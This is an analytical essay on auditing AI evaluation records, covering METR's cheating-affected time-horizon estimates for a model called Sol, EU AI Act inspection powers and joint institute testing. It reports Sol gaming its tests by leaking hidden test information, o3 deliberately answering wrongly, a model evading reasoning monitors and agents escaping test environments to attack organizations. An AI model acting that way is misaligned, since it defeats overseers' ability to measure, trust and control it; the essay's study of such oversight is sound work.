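METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. The tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to try the task and averages the successful times. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the *50 percent time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is one half. If t is the human time and h is the horizon, the curve has the form

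1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 11.3 hours and b is 1. The model would then have a 92 percent chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50 percent chance at 11.3 hours and about a 20 percent chance at 45 hours. These are human hours, and the model itself usually works several times faster. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, leading models had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

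To test a model, METR connects it to a harness and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Staff and software flag runs that may involve cheating. Several people review the flagged runs and decide how to score them before METR fits the curve.

### Three results from the same runs

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

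| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest of the three estimates puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

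Each way of treating a cheating run can mislead. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of that confidence interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

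METR's long tasks were already a weak point. METR regards any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. When it introduced this set of tasks, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

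METR set its rule on cheating before it tested Sol, and it disclosed the results that other rules would have produced. An evaluator without a fixed rule could calculate all three results and publish the most convenient one. A developer might prefer 270 hours when advertising its model and 11.3 hours when trying to reassure a regulator.

Even with a fixed rule, someone has to decide which runs it applies to. If a model opens a file that the task's designer forgot to remove, one reviewer might call it cheating and another might consider it legitimate. A reader needs the transcript to judge, as well as the exact instructions, because METR believes that their wording affects how often a model cheats.

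The audit of computer-using AI agents in *EnvOS* (2026) shows how much interpretation a written rule may need. The paper registered its rules in advance and later recalculated the results from the text of those rules, without using the original scoring program. This required 14 decisions about what the text meant, two of them made after looking at the data. One of those two kept 14 attempts by a Claude Sonnet model that would otherwise have been void. The paper discloses this, so a reader can recalculate the results under the stricter reading.

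### Protocol and test article

The other parts of a GLP study can be matched to parts of METR's test. METR doesn't claim to follow GLP, and the matches are the author's own except where a source makes them.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from a network of public bodies in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union and Kenya. It covers tests that a computer scores automatically. It largely leaves tests of AI agents, such as METR's, to other guides, but notes that many of its practices also apply to those tests.

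METR publishes its general method, its analysis code and its standard rule on cheating. Its post on Sol does not include a protocol in the GLP sense, a dated plan for that test. NAAIMES uses "protocol" to mean all the procedures of an evaluation, such as which questions to include, how to word the prompts and how to score the answers. Evaluators may revise these as they learn how to get the best out of a model, but they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This record is close to a GLP amendment but lacks the study director's signature.

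Evaluators can inflate a score by adjusting the prompts until the model does well on the questions used for the reported score. The guide therefore suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the questions for adjusting the setup, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final result. METR's separate practice tasks serve the same purpose.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents that do research, is stricter. Before the run, evaluators would have to register the task, the model, its tools and budget, the rules for a valid result, when to stop and how to analyze the data. They would also set a limit on the overall risk of a false success, and every audit they started, finished or not, would use up part of it. Otherwise an evaluator could run twenty audits, each with a 5 percent chance of a false success, and expect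 about one to succeed by luck.

*The test article* includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each task) and any safeguards. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's final version and to one it called "railfree", which presumably lacked some safeguards. METR doesn't specify in its post which version produced the three estimates, or what system prompt it used. Developers sometimes disclose such details, as Anthropic did when it reported testing Opus 5.5 without the released product's extra safeguards.

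METR used Sol over an online connection to OpenAI's computers. An FDA chemist can test the feed used in a rat study, but METR had to trust OpenAI to connect it to the right model. OpenAI could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which would help an auditor who later had access to its systems but would not prove which weights had answered METR's requests.

NAAIMES tells evaluators to record the model version, the company that hosts it, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. The host matters because the same model can have different abilities when run by different companies, for instance if one compresses the weights to save money. A configuration error can also weaken a model in a way that isn't obvious from its average score.

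### A reserve sample of a model

A preserved model version can serve as a reserve sample only if someone can still run it. METR needed to rerun older models in January 2026, when it switched to a larger set of tasks. It produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026). It left out others because they would have needed major changes to the harness or were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

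METR was also moving from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate, but a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and another model, o3, did score better in Vivaria. An auditor who reran an old test in a new harness could mistake such a difference for an error in the original result.

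METR doesn't mention any commitment by OpenAI to preserve the version of Sol that METR tested. Storing the weights would cost OpenAI little compared with storing a laboratory's reserve samples, which eventually decay, but OpenAI would also have to keep the software that runs the model.

### Transcripts, scores and deviations

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes what an agent's log should contain. The log should begin with the agent's instructions, tools and limits, then record each step, including the model's reasoning and any error messages, and end with the submission and how the grader scored it. It should include what the grader saw and the criteria it applied, because graders make mistakes too. A scoring bug in HCAST, a collection that supplies many of METR's tasks, led to a 16 percent underestimate for Claude Sonnet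 4.5. NAAIMES likewise asks evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and any judge model, along with an identifier for the exact version of the code.

METR publishes data from its time-horizon tests so others can check how it fitted the curves. Its post on Sol describes the two examples of cheating but doesn't reproduce the transcripts. System cards normally contain only results and selected excerpts, although some public leaderboards for coding agents have begun to release full logs.

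Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. Developers could train later models on published tasks and answers, which would ruin the test, and some transcripts contain instructions for cyberattacks or weapons. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, recommends keeping such material from the public while sharing it, where appropriate, with governments and other vetted recipients. An auditor could likewise read the transcripts in confidence and publish only the findings.

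Redactions can leave readers with little to check. In November, METR reported on how fast AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. To protect confidential information, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

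*Deviations* from the plan are common in AI testing. METR often restarts runs because its software breaks or a task needs fixing. It reports some of its changes well. In January it disclosed that it had removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring was wrong. In March it corrected a statistical mistake and recorded the correction in a dated note on its website. For Sol, it disclosed the cheating and how much it affected the result, but not how many runs it had restarted or which ones it had rescored.

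NAAIMES recommends labeling each run as a debugging, development or final run. The label helps an auditor only if the evaluator applied it before seeing the score.

### Who answers for the result

A GLP study has one study director, who signs the report. METR published the Sol post under its own name, as developers usually do with system cards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update on the abilities of public models, lists eleven contributors. Under GLP, one of them would have to sign for the conduct of the whole study.

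GLP also requires a quality assurance unit whose staff took no part in the study. METR has several people review suspicious runs but doesn't say whether they also helped run the test. Other evaluators check their own work in similar ways. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a search of 6,390 transcripts for faults such as refusals and misused tools. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating and encourages evaluators to disclose how they reviewed their transcripts. A quality assurance unit would also compare the published report with the logs and tell management about any discrepancy.

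Developers can influence the final text of an evaluation report, as sponsors can with a laboratory study. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR says that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on nonpublic information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In September, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit METR's summary of a test of Opus 5.5. If METR followed the OECD's advice to laboratories, it would keep the drafts and the developer's comments so that an inspector could see what had changed.

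METR doesn't state in the Sol post where it archives the transcripts or for how long. Even if it keeps them indefinitely, an outside auditor would need the companies' consent or a legal power to see them.

### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card would describe who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It would also give their assumptions, the reasons for their choices and the limits of their findings.

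The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each of these points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure how much a report disclosed, so a report on a badly run test could score well.

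Reports may have improved since then. METR's posts on Sol and Opus 5.5 both begin with a note on independence, list the access METR received and explain the company's right to review the text. An audit card would make such disclosures routine. It would resemble the compliance statement that accompanies a GLP study, and a reader who doubted it would still need the logs to check it.

### Twelve passes in forty attempts

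Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into a test network in 12 of 40 attempts, a pass rate of 30 percent. An auditor traces this figure back to the harness's log, as an FDA inspector would trace an average weight back to the weighing sheets. The log lists 46 attempts. The transcripts of 40 match the report, but somebody removed the other six transcripts and their scores without recording a reason.

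The auditor can conclude that the report omitted six attempts and that the pass rate for all 46 logged attempts was between 26 percent (12 passes, if all six failed) and 39 percent (18 passes, if all six passed). She can't conclude that the developer cheated, or even that the reported figure is too low.

The developer may have had an innocent reason to remove the six attempts, which might have crashed before the model could do anything. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, filtered out empty and incomplete runs before analyzing their own logs, and they treat this as a normal part of preparing data. If the six attempts did crash, a crash report written at the time would justify leaving them out, and 12 in 40 would be a fair result. The developer's mistake was to remove them without keeping that evidence.

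The gap's importance for safety depends on the decision the test informs. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards at a pass rate of 50 percent, the rate would still be below the threshold with all six counted as passes. If the threshold were 35 percent, the auditor could not confirm that the model had stayed below it.

The auditor should also allow for luck, since another 46 attempts would probably give a somewhat different result. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for 12 passes in 40 attempts is about 18 to 45 percent. If she calculates the interval with all the missing results counted as failures, and again with all of them counted as passes, the combined range is about 16 to 54 percent, which includes the 50 percent threshold.

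Choosing which attempts to repeat can distort a result far more than six missing transcripts, even if every transcript kept is genuine. Suppose the model has a 30 percent chance of passing each attempt. If the developer throws out every pass and reruns it once, the reported pass rate will be about 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If the developer instead throws out every failure and reruns it once, the rate will be about 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent.

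A protocol could remove the incentive by counting each unexplained missing attempt as the result the developer would least want. For a dangerous ability, that means counting it as a pass, so the developer in this example would have to report 18 in 46. The rule would not help with attempts that never appeared in the log.

### Repeating the test

A long rat study takes two years to repeat. Repeating METR's test would take about a day if nothing went wrong, though the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. An auditor who doubted a result could therefore often ask for a rerun as well as the records.

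In practice, access and money limit this. METR could use Opus 5.5 for only ten business days before the model's release, and tested it on five tasks. Long agent runs use a lot of computing time. METR also lacks the capacity to test every important model. At one point this year, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon.

The tools also change because models become too capable for them. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one that required models to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. A program can quickly rescore a coding task, but repeating the design task would require researchers to read the new designs, and they might judge them by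 a slightly different standard.

A second run can also give a different result with the same model and harness. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, but NAAIMES notes that outputs still vary even at a temperature of zero. One cause is how the host groups requests from different users for processing. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

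An auditor therefore has to know how much variation to expect before treating a difference as suspicious. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of passing each attempt, and two honest evaluators each make 40 independent attempts. The typical difference between their pass rates, measured as a standard deviation, is

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. They will differ by more than 20 points about one time in twenty. If one evaluator reports 12 passes and the other reports 16, the auditor has no reason to suspect either. With 400 attempts each, the typical difference would be about 3 points, and a gap of 10 would need an explanation. AI evaluators can afford such large samples more easily than toxicologists can, at least when each attempt is short.

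### Protecting the logs

Digital logs are easy to copy for an auditor and just as easy to edit. A cryptographic fingerprint, or *hash*, can reveal an edit, and evaluators can link the hashes so that they protect the order of the entries as well. The software calculates each new hash from the latest entry and the hash before it:

hash 200 = H(hash 199, entry 200)

H is the function that produces the hash. Suppose a transcript has 500 entries and the evaluator gives an outsider a copy of the last hash. If somebody later changes entry 200, its hash and every later hash will change, so the last hash will no longer match the outsider's copy. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the log, because only someone with the secret key can produce the signature.

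Neither method detects a log that was false when it was written, or a run that nobody logged. *EnvOS* illustrates the first limit. Anyone can check its frozen rules against their recorded hashes, but it still recalculates the results from the original logs.

Numbering the runs in advance protects better against omissions if an outsider issues the numbers. Outside numbering would have revealed the six missing attempts even if the developer had deleted them from its own log. The auditor would also want the host's usage records to look for runs made without a number.

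Privacy rules can interfere with that last check. When METR tests openly available models on another company's computers, it requires the host not to retain any data, so that METR's private tasks don't leak. The host then has no transcripts to compare with METR's. As a compromise, hosts could keep the time and length of each request but not its contents, which would be enough to count the runs.

### A model that recognizes the test

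Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. METR observed that Sol often reasoned about its test environment. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and so should answer some wrong.

Transcripts can help evaluators find what revealed to a model that it was being tested. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only after the test was released. An evaluator could remove such a clue, rerun the test and see whether the model behaved differently. Rerunning the test without removing the clue would probably reproduce the problem.

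However, the transcript may contain no sign that the model was aware of being tested. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report when a model mentions being tested, but warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. In November OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, according to the system card quoted by thezvi. An auditor could confirm that the archive contained all of that reasoning and still not know why the model acted as it did.

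METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI and METR could detect this misconduct, they would probably also detect more serious tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, evaluators can't rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

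## Legal powers to inspect AI evaluation records in the European Union and the United States

In May 2026 European regulators could test a leading American AI model only if its developer let them. OpenAI had offered the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. On August 2 the Commission gained enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act of 2024 over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office, which exercises these powers, could then compel companies to cooperate instead of only engaging with them informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

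### Documents on request

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, lets the Commission ask a company for the documentation the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The company must answer, and it remains responsible for mistakes even if its lawyers reply.

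The article doesn't mention transcripts or scoring logs. "Any additional information" seems broad enough to include them, but the Commission would have to explain why it needed them. An FDA inspector doesn't have to explain why raw data is needed, because the GLP rules define it and require the laboratory to show it.

Most providers of the most advanced models have signed a Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments for meeting the Act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The code's safety and security chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim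 version in the meantime. Companies may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

The Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It must also explain the tasks, the scoring and the methods the company used to draw out the model's abilities. Each update needs a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the change, much like an amendment to a GLP report.

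The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and "a sufficiently large number" more if the AI Office asks. Five transcripts can help a reader understand a test, but they are a poor way to catch fraud. If 1 percent of the transcripts were false, five random ones would include a false one about 5 percent of the time. If 10 percent were false, the chance would be 41 percent.

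The company also draws the sample itself, so a dishonest company could keep drawing until it got five transcripts it liked. The AI Office could prevent this by first obtaining a numbered list of all the runs, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each transcript, and then choosing the sample itself.

The code requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. FDA requires laboratories to keep most GLP records for less time, but the ten-year rule does not cover transcripts. The promise to supply more samples on request implies that a company will keep its transcripts for a while. However, a company that deleted them after a year would not clearly break the ten-year rule, and the AI Office would have only the company's own account to check.

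### Testing the model itself

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to assess compliance if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that run the model, up to everything the company's own employees can reach. The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. METR had to trust OpenAI to connect it to the right version of GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the Commission could demand enough access to check the version.

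The Commission can also make the company stop logging how the Commission uses the model. This makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and train a later model on them. But the Commission might then hold the only records of the test, and would need to protect them against later changes in case the company disputed the result.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the company under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude experts with such ties. Many experienced evaluators have worked with developers, so a strict policy on these ties could leave the Commission with few people to choose from.

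These powers let the Commission rerun a test more easily than FDA usually can, and FDA rarely repeats a sponsor's animal study. The Commission's inspection powers are weaker than FDA's, because neither article provides for an unannounced visit to a company's offices and both require the Commission to state what it wants and set a deadline. An AI company that received a request for transcripts would have time to change its files, as staff at CCIC Huatongwei did before FDA arrived. The changes could go undetected unless the company had already deposited fingerprints of the files with an outsider.

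### Fines and withdrawal

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, withholding documents, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or refusing access to the model. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The company can challenge the amount at the EU's Court of Justice, which can reduce or increase it.

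The maximum fine is the same for hiding evidence of a violation as for the violation itself. A company with damaging transcripts might therefore refuse to hand them over and hope for a smaller fine. The Commission can discourage this by treating a long refusal as more serious, because it must consider the gravity and duration of the offense. FDA's penalty is simpler, since a laboratory that refuses inspection makes its study worthless to the sponsor.

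*Article 93* lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the company risks a fine if it doesn't comply. In urgent cases the Commission can order a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission has preliminary grounds for finding a violation.

| | FDA and a new drug | The Commission and an AI model |
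|---|---|---|
| Seeing the records | Inspectors read and copy them at the laboratory | The company sends them on request |
| Choosing what to check | The inspector picks the studies and animals | The company supplies at least five random samples per relevant evaluation, and more on request |
| Retesting | Mostly limited to samples of the test article | The Commission or its experts can test the model |
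| Refusal | FDA won't consider the study | The Commission can fine the company |
| Sale | Needs FDA's approval first | Needs no approval, but the Commission can restrict it |

### Requests since August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but that was a Saturday, so August 24 is more plausible. One set of questions covered safety, including how companies used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that this was the first use of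 the new powers (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

These requests to model providers were probably binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, answering a simple request is voluntary when it concerns certain AI *systems*, such as those that a company builds on its own model. The rules for the *models* themselves contain no such exception. Article 91 requires the provider to answer, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied, so the Commission had no need to test whether the requests were binding.

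The requests followed incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organizations. In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely solely on what companies told it.

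On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). If she is right, a legal duty to hand over records would not be enough, because a company can't report an incident that it failed to log or notice.

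In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Its approach is still to start with informal discussions with companies and use its formal powers only if those fail.

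### Models that are still in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model before it reaches the market, which is when companies produce many of their evaluation records. A Commission official said that the rules don't apply during testing unless the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research.

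Once a company releases a model, it must document the relevant evaluations, including those from before the release. But under the official's interpretation, if a company uses a model internally for months and never sells it, the Commission might have no right to see its evaluations unless the model caused trouble outside the company. FDA's powers have a similar gap. A laboratory has to show inspectors only the studies that fall under GLP, and a company that abandons a drug never has to defend its data in an application.

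### Private auditors in the United States

American measures rely more on private auditors. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. A developer may release several models in a year, so auditors would often have to reconstruct tests that ended months earlier, which they could do only if the developer had kept the transcripts and a complete list of runs. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will also have the same reason as contract laboratories to please their clients.

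California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. With a registry, a regulator would at least know who was doing the audits, whereas EPA didn't know most of the laboratories that tested disinfectants. But registering auditors doesn't give them the right to see a developer's transcripts. The registry and the audit law would work better together, since the law would give auditors that access.

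The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that turned an auditor away would break a public promise but face no legal penalty. The same is true of the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to embed outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator could watch the work as it happened, as the FDA investigator did at Jiangsu Kerbio, and would be more likely than a visiting auditor to hear about runs that nobody archived. But the company would decide which meetings and systems the evaluator could enter, and it could end the arrangement. The terms of the arrangement matter as much as being on site, as shown by OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions.

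### Four proposals

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in other fields and borrowed from them for their proposal. They argued that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers accountable, and that outside auditors need institutional support. Their proposal addresses evaluation records indirectly, through the auditor's right to confidential information. They were mainly concerned with algorithms already in use, which can harm people in ways the developer never tested for, so evaluation transcripts would give auditors only part of what they need.

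*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes an approval process modeled on FDA's, in which the largest AI projects would need a regulator's approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, based partly on experiments on the model. The first approval would address the risk of a model escaping during testing, which ordinary market controls do not cover. A regulator with this power could demand transcripts as a condition of approval, but it would still need rules on which runs to record and how long to keep them, since IBT sent FDA false data even though FDA already had the power to approve drugs.

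The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, emphasized in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that FDA's system makes companies produce information that would not otherwise exist, since few would run an expensive trial without a reason. The institute also traced much of FDA's strength to its control over market entry. These points support requiring AI evaluations, and record-keeping rules then determine whether anyone can trust the information they produce.

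*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) comes closest to proposing an audit of raw evaluation records. Auditors would use secure access to nonpublic information to verify a company's safety and security claims. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from a limited audit over a fixed period to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. These levels would help readers interpret a report that found no problems, which would be much more reassuring from an auditor who had searched all the logs than from one who had read five transcripts chosen by the developer.

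### Leverage without approval

An obvious objection to using FDA inspections as a precedent is that FDA gets its leverage from controlling market entry, since it can withhold approval if it is unsure about a drug. AI developers, by contrast, can release a model in Europe or the United States without waiting for a regulator to read the evaluations. The European code also lets a cooperative company deliver its full Model Report after release.

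The Commission's power to restrict a model narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. Removing a product already on sale is hard, as FDA found with naproxen, and the Commission would face a similar problem with an AI model that thousands of businesses had built into their products. It would have to justify the disruption, and customers would probably support the developer. If the developer had published the weights, withdrawing the model would not recover downloaded copies.

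Fines are easier to use because they don't require the Commission to take a useful product away from anyone. But a fast-growing company may be willing to pay even 3 percent of last year's turnover to keep its records private or release a model a few months early. Bloomberg also noted that formal probes could increase tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A developer could also keep its best model out of Europe, although it would give up a large market.

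Government buyers could put inspection rights in their contracts. A ministry could, for example, refuse to buy a model unless an auditor had traced the published results back to the transcripts. The ministry's position would then be closer to FDA's, because the developer would need its approval and the ministry wouldn't have to prove anything. This approach works only on developers that want the contract, and only if the ministry is willing to go without the model. If every department needs the same product immediately, officials will be tempted to waive the requirement.

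Insurers could also ask for an audit before covering a developer against damage claims. They would have money at stake and could charge more when a developer kept poor records. But a policy normally limits how much the insurer must pay, so the insurer would have little financial reason to investigate the risk of catastrophes with losses far beyond that limit. Many AI safety evaluations are meant to measure this kind of risk.

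These alternatives could still work for auditing evaluation records, which is a narrower task than deciding which models may be sold. The regulator mainly needs to make refusal worse for the company than disclosure. A fine that grew for as long as the company withheld the records could do that. The Commission could also treat a safety claim without transcripts as unsupported, following the logic of FDA's refusal rule. The company would then have to repeat the evaluation or defend a risk assessment that lacked evidence for that claim.

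## Joint AI testing by national institutes and the case for mutual acceptance

Eleven jurisdictions have set up AI safety institutes or similar public bodies to test AI models, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. If every institute tests every important model, they will repeat much of one another's work, but dividing the work requires each to trust results it did not produce. Chemical regulators dealt with the same problem through the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system. A network of AI institutes has run three joint exercises, which give some idea of how far one team could trust another's results.

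### One model, three scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

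For a pilot in October and November 2024, teams from the United States, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They used school math problems and a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, to see whether the model would make up answers. They knew that both tests were probably too easy to separate good models, but they mainly wanted to compare their own methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

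| Team | Math problems, percent correct | Reading test, F1 score | How the team set up the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

(An F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.)

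Singapore's first math score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent. No one could have told from the scores alone whether the model had made math errors or the software had misread its answers.

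The reading scores differed by more than nine points even though the code had no errors. The American team had spent extra time on its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering. If a law required safeguards for any model that scored above 80, the American result would have triggered it and the other two would not have. If countries accepted one another's scores without agreeing on how hard testers should try to get a model's best performance, a developer could choose the institute that tried least.

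### Ten languages, then agents

The network published its second exercise in February 2025. Singapore tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and native speakers who checked the grades found discrepancies in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that human reviewers also sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

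Australia and Japan repeated the Chinese and Japanese tests on slightly different computing setups. A mutual acceptance system would need reruns like these from time to time. The UK also ran two hacking tests on Mistral Large. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand, and they spent less time afterward interpreting the results.

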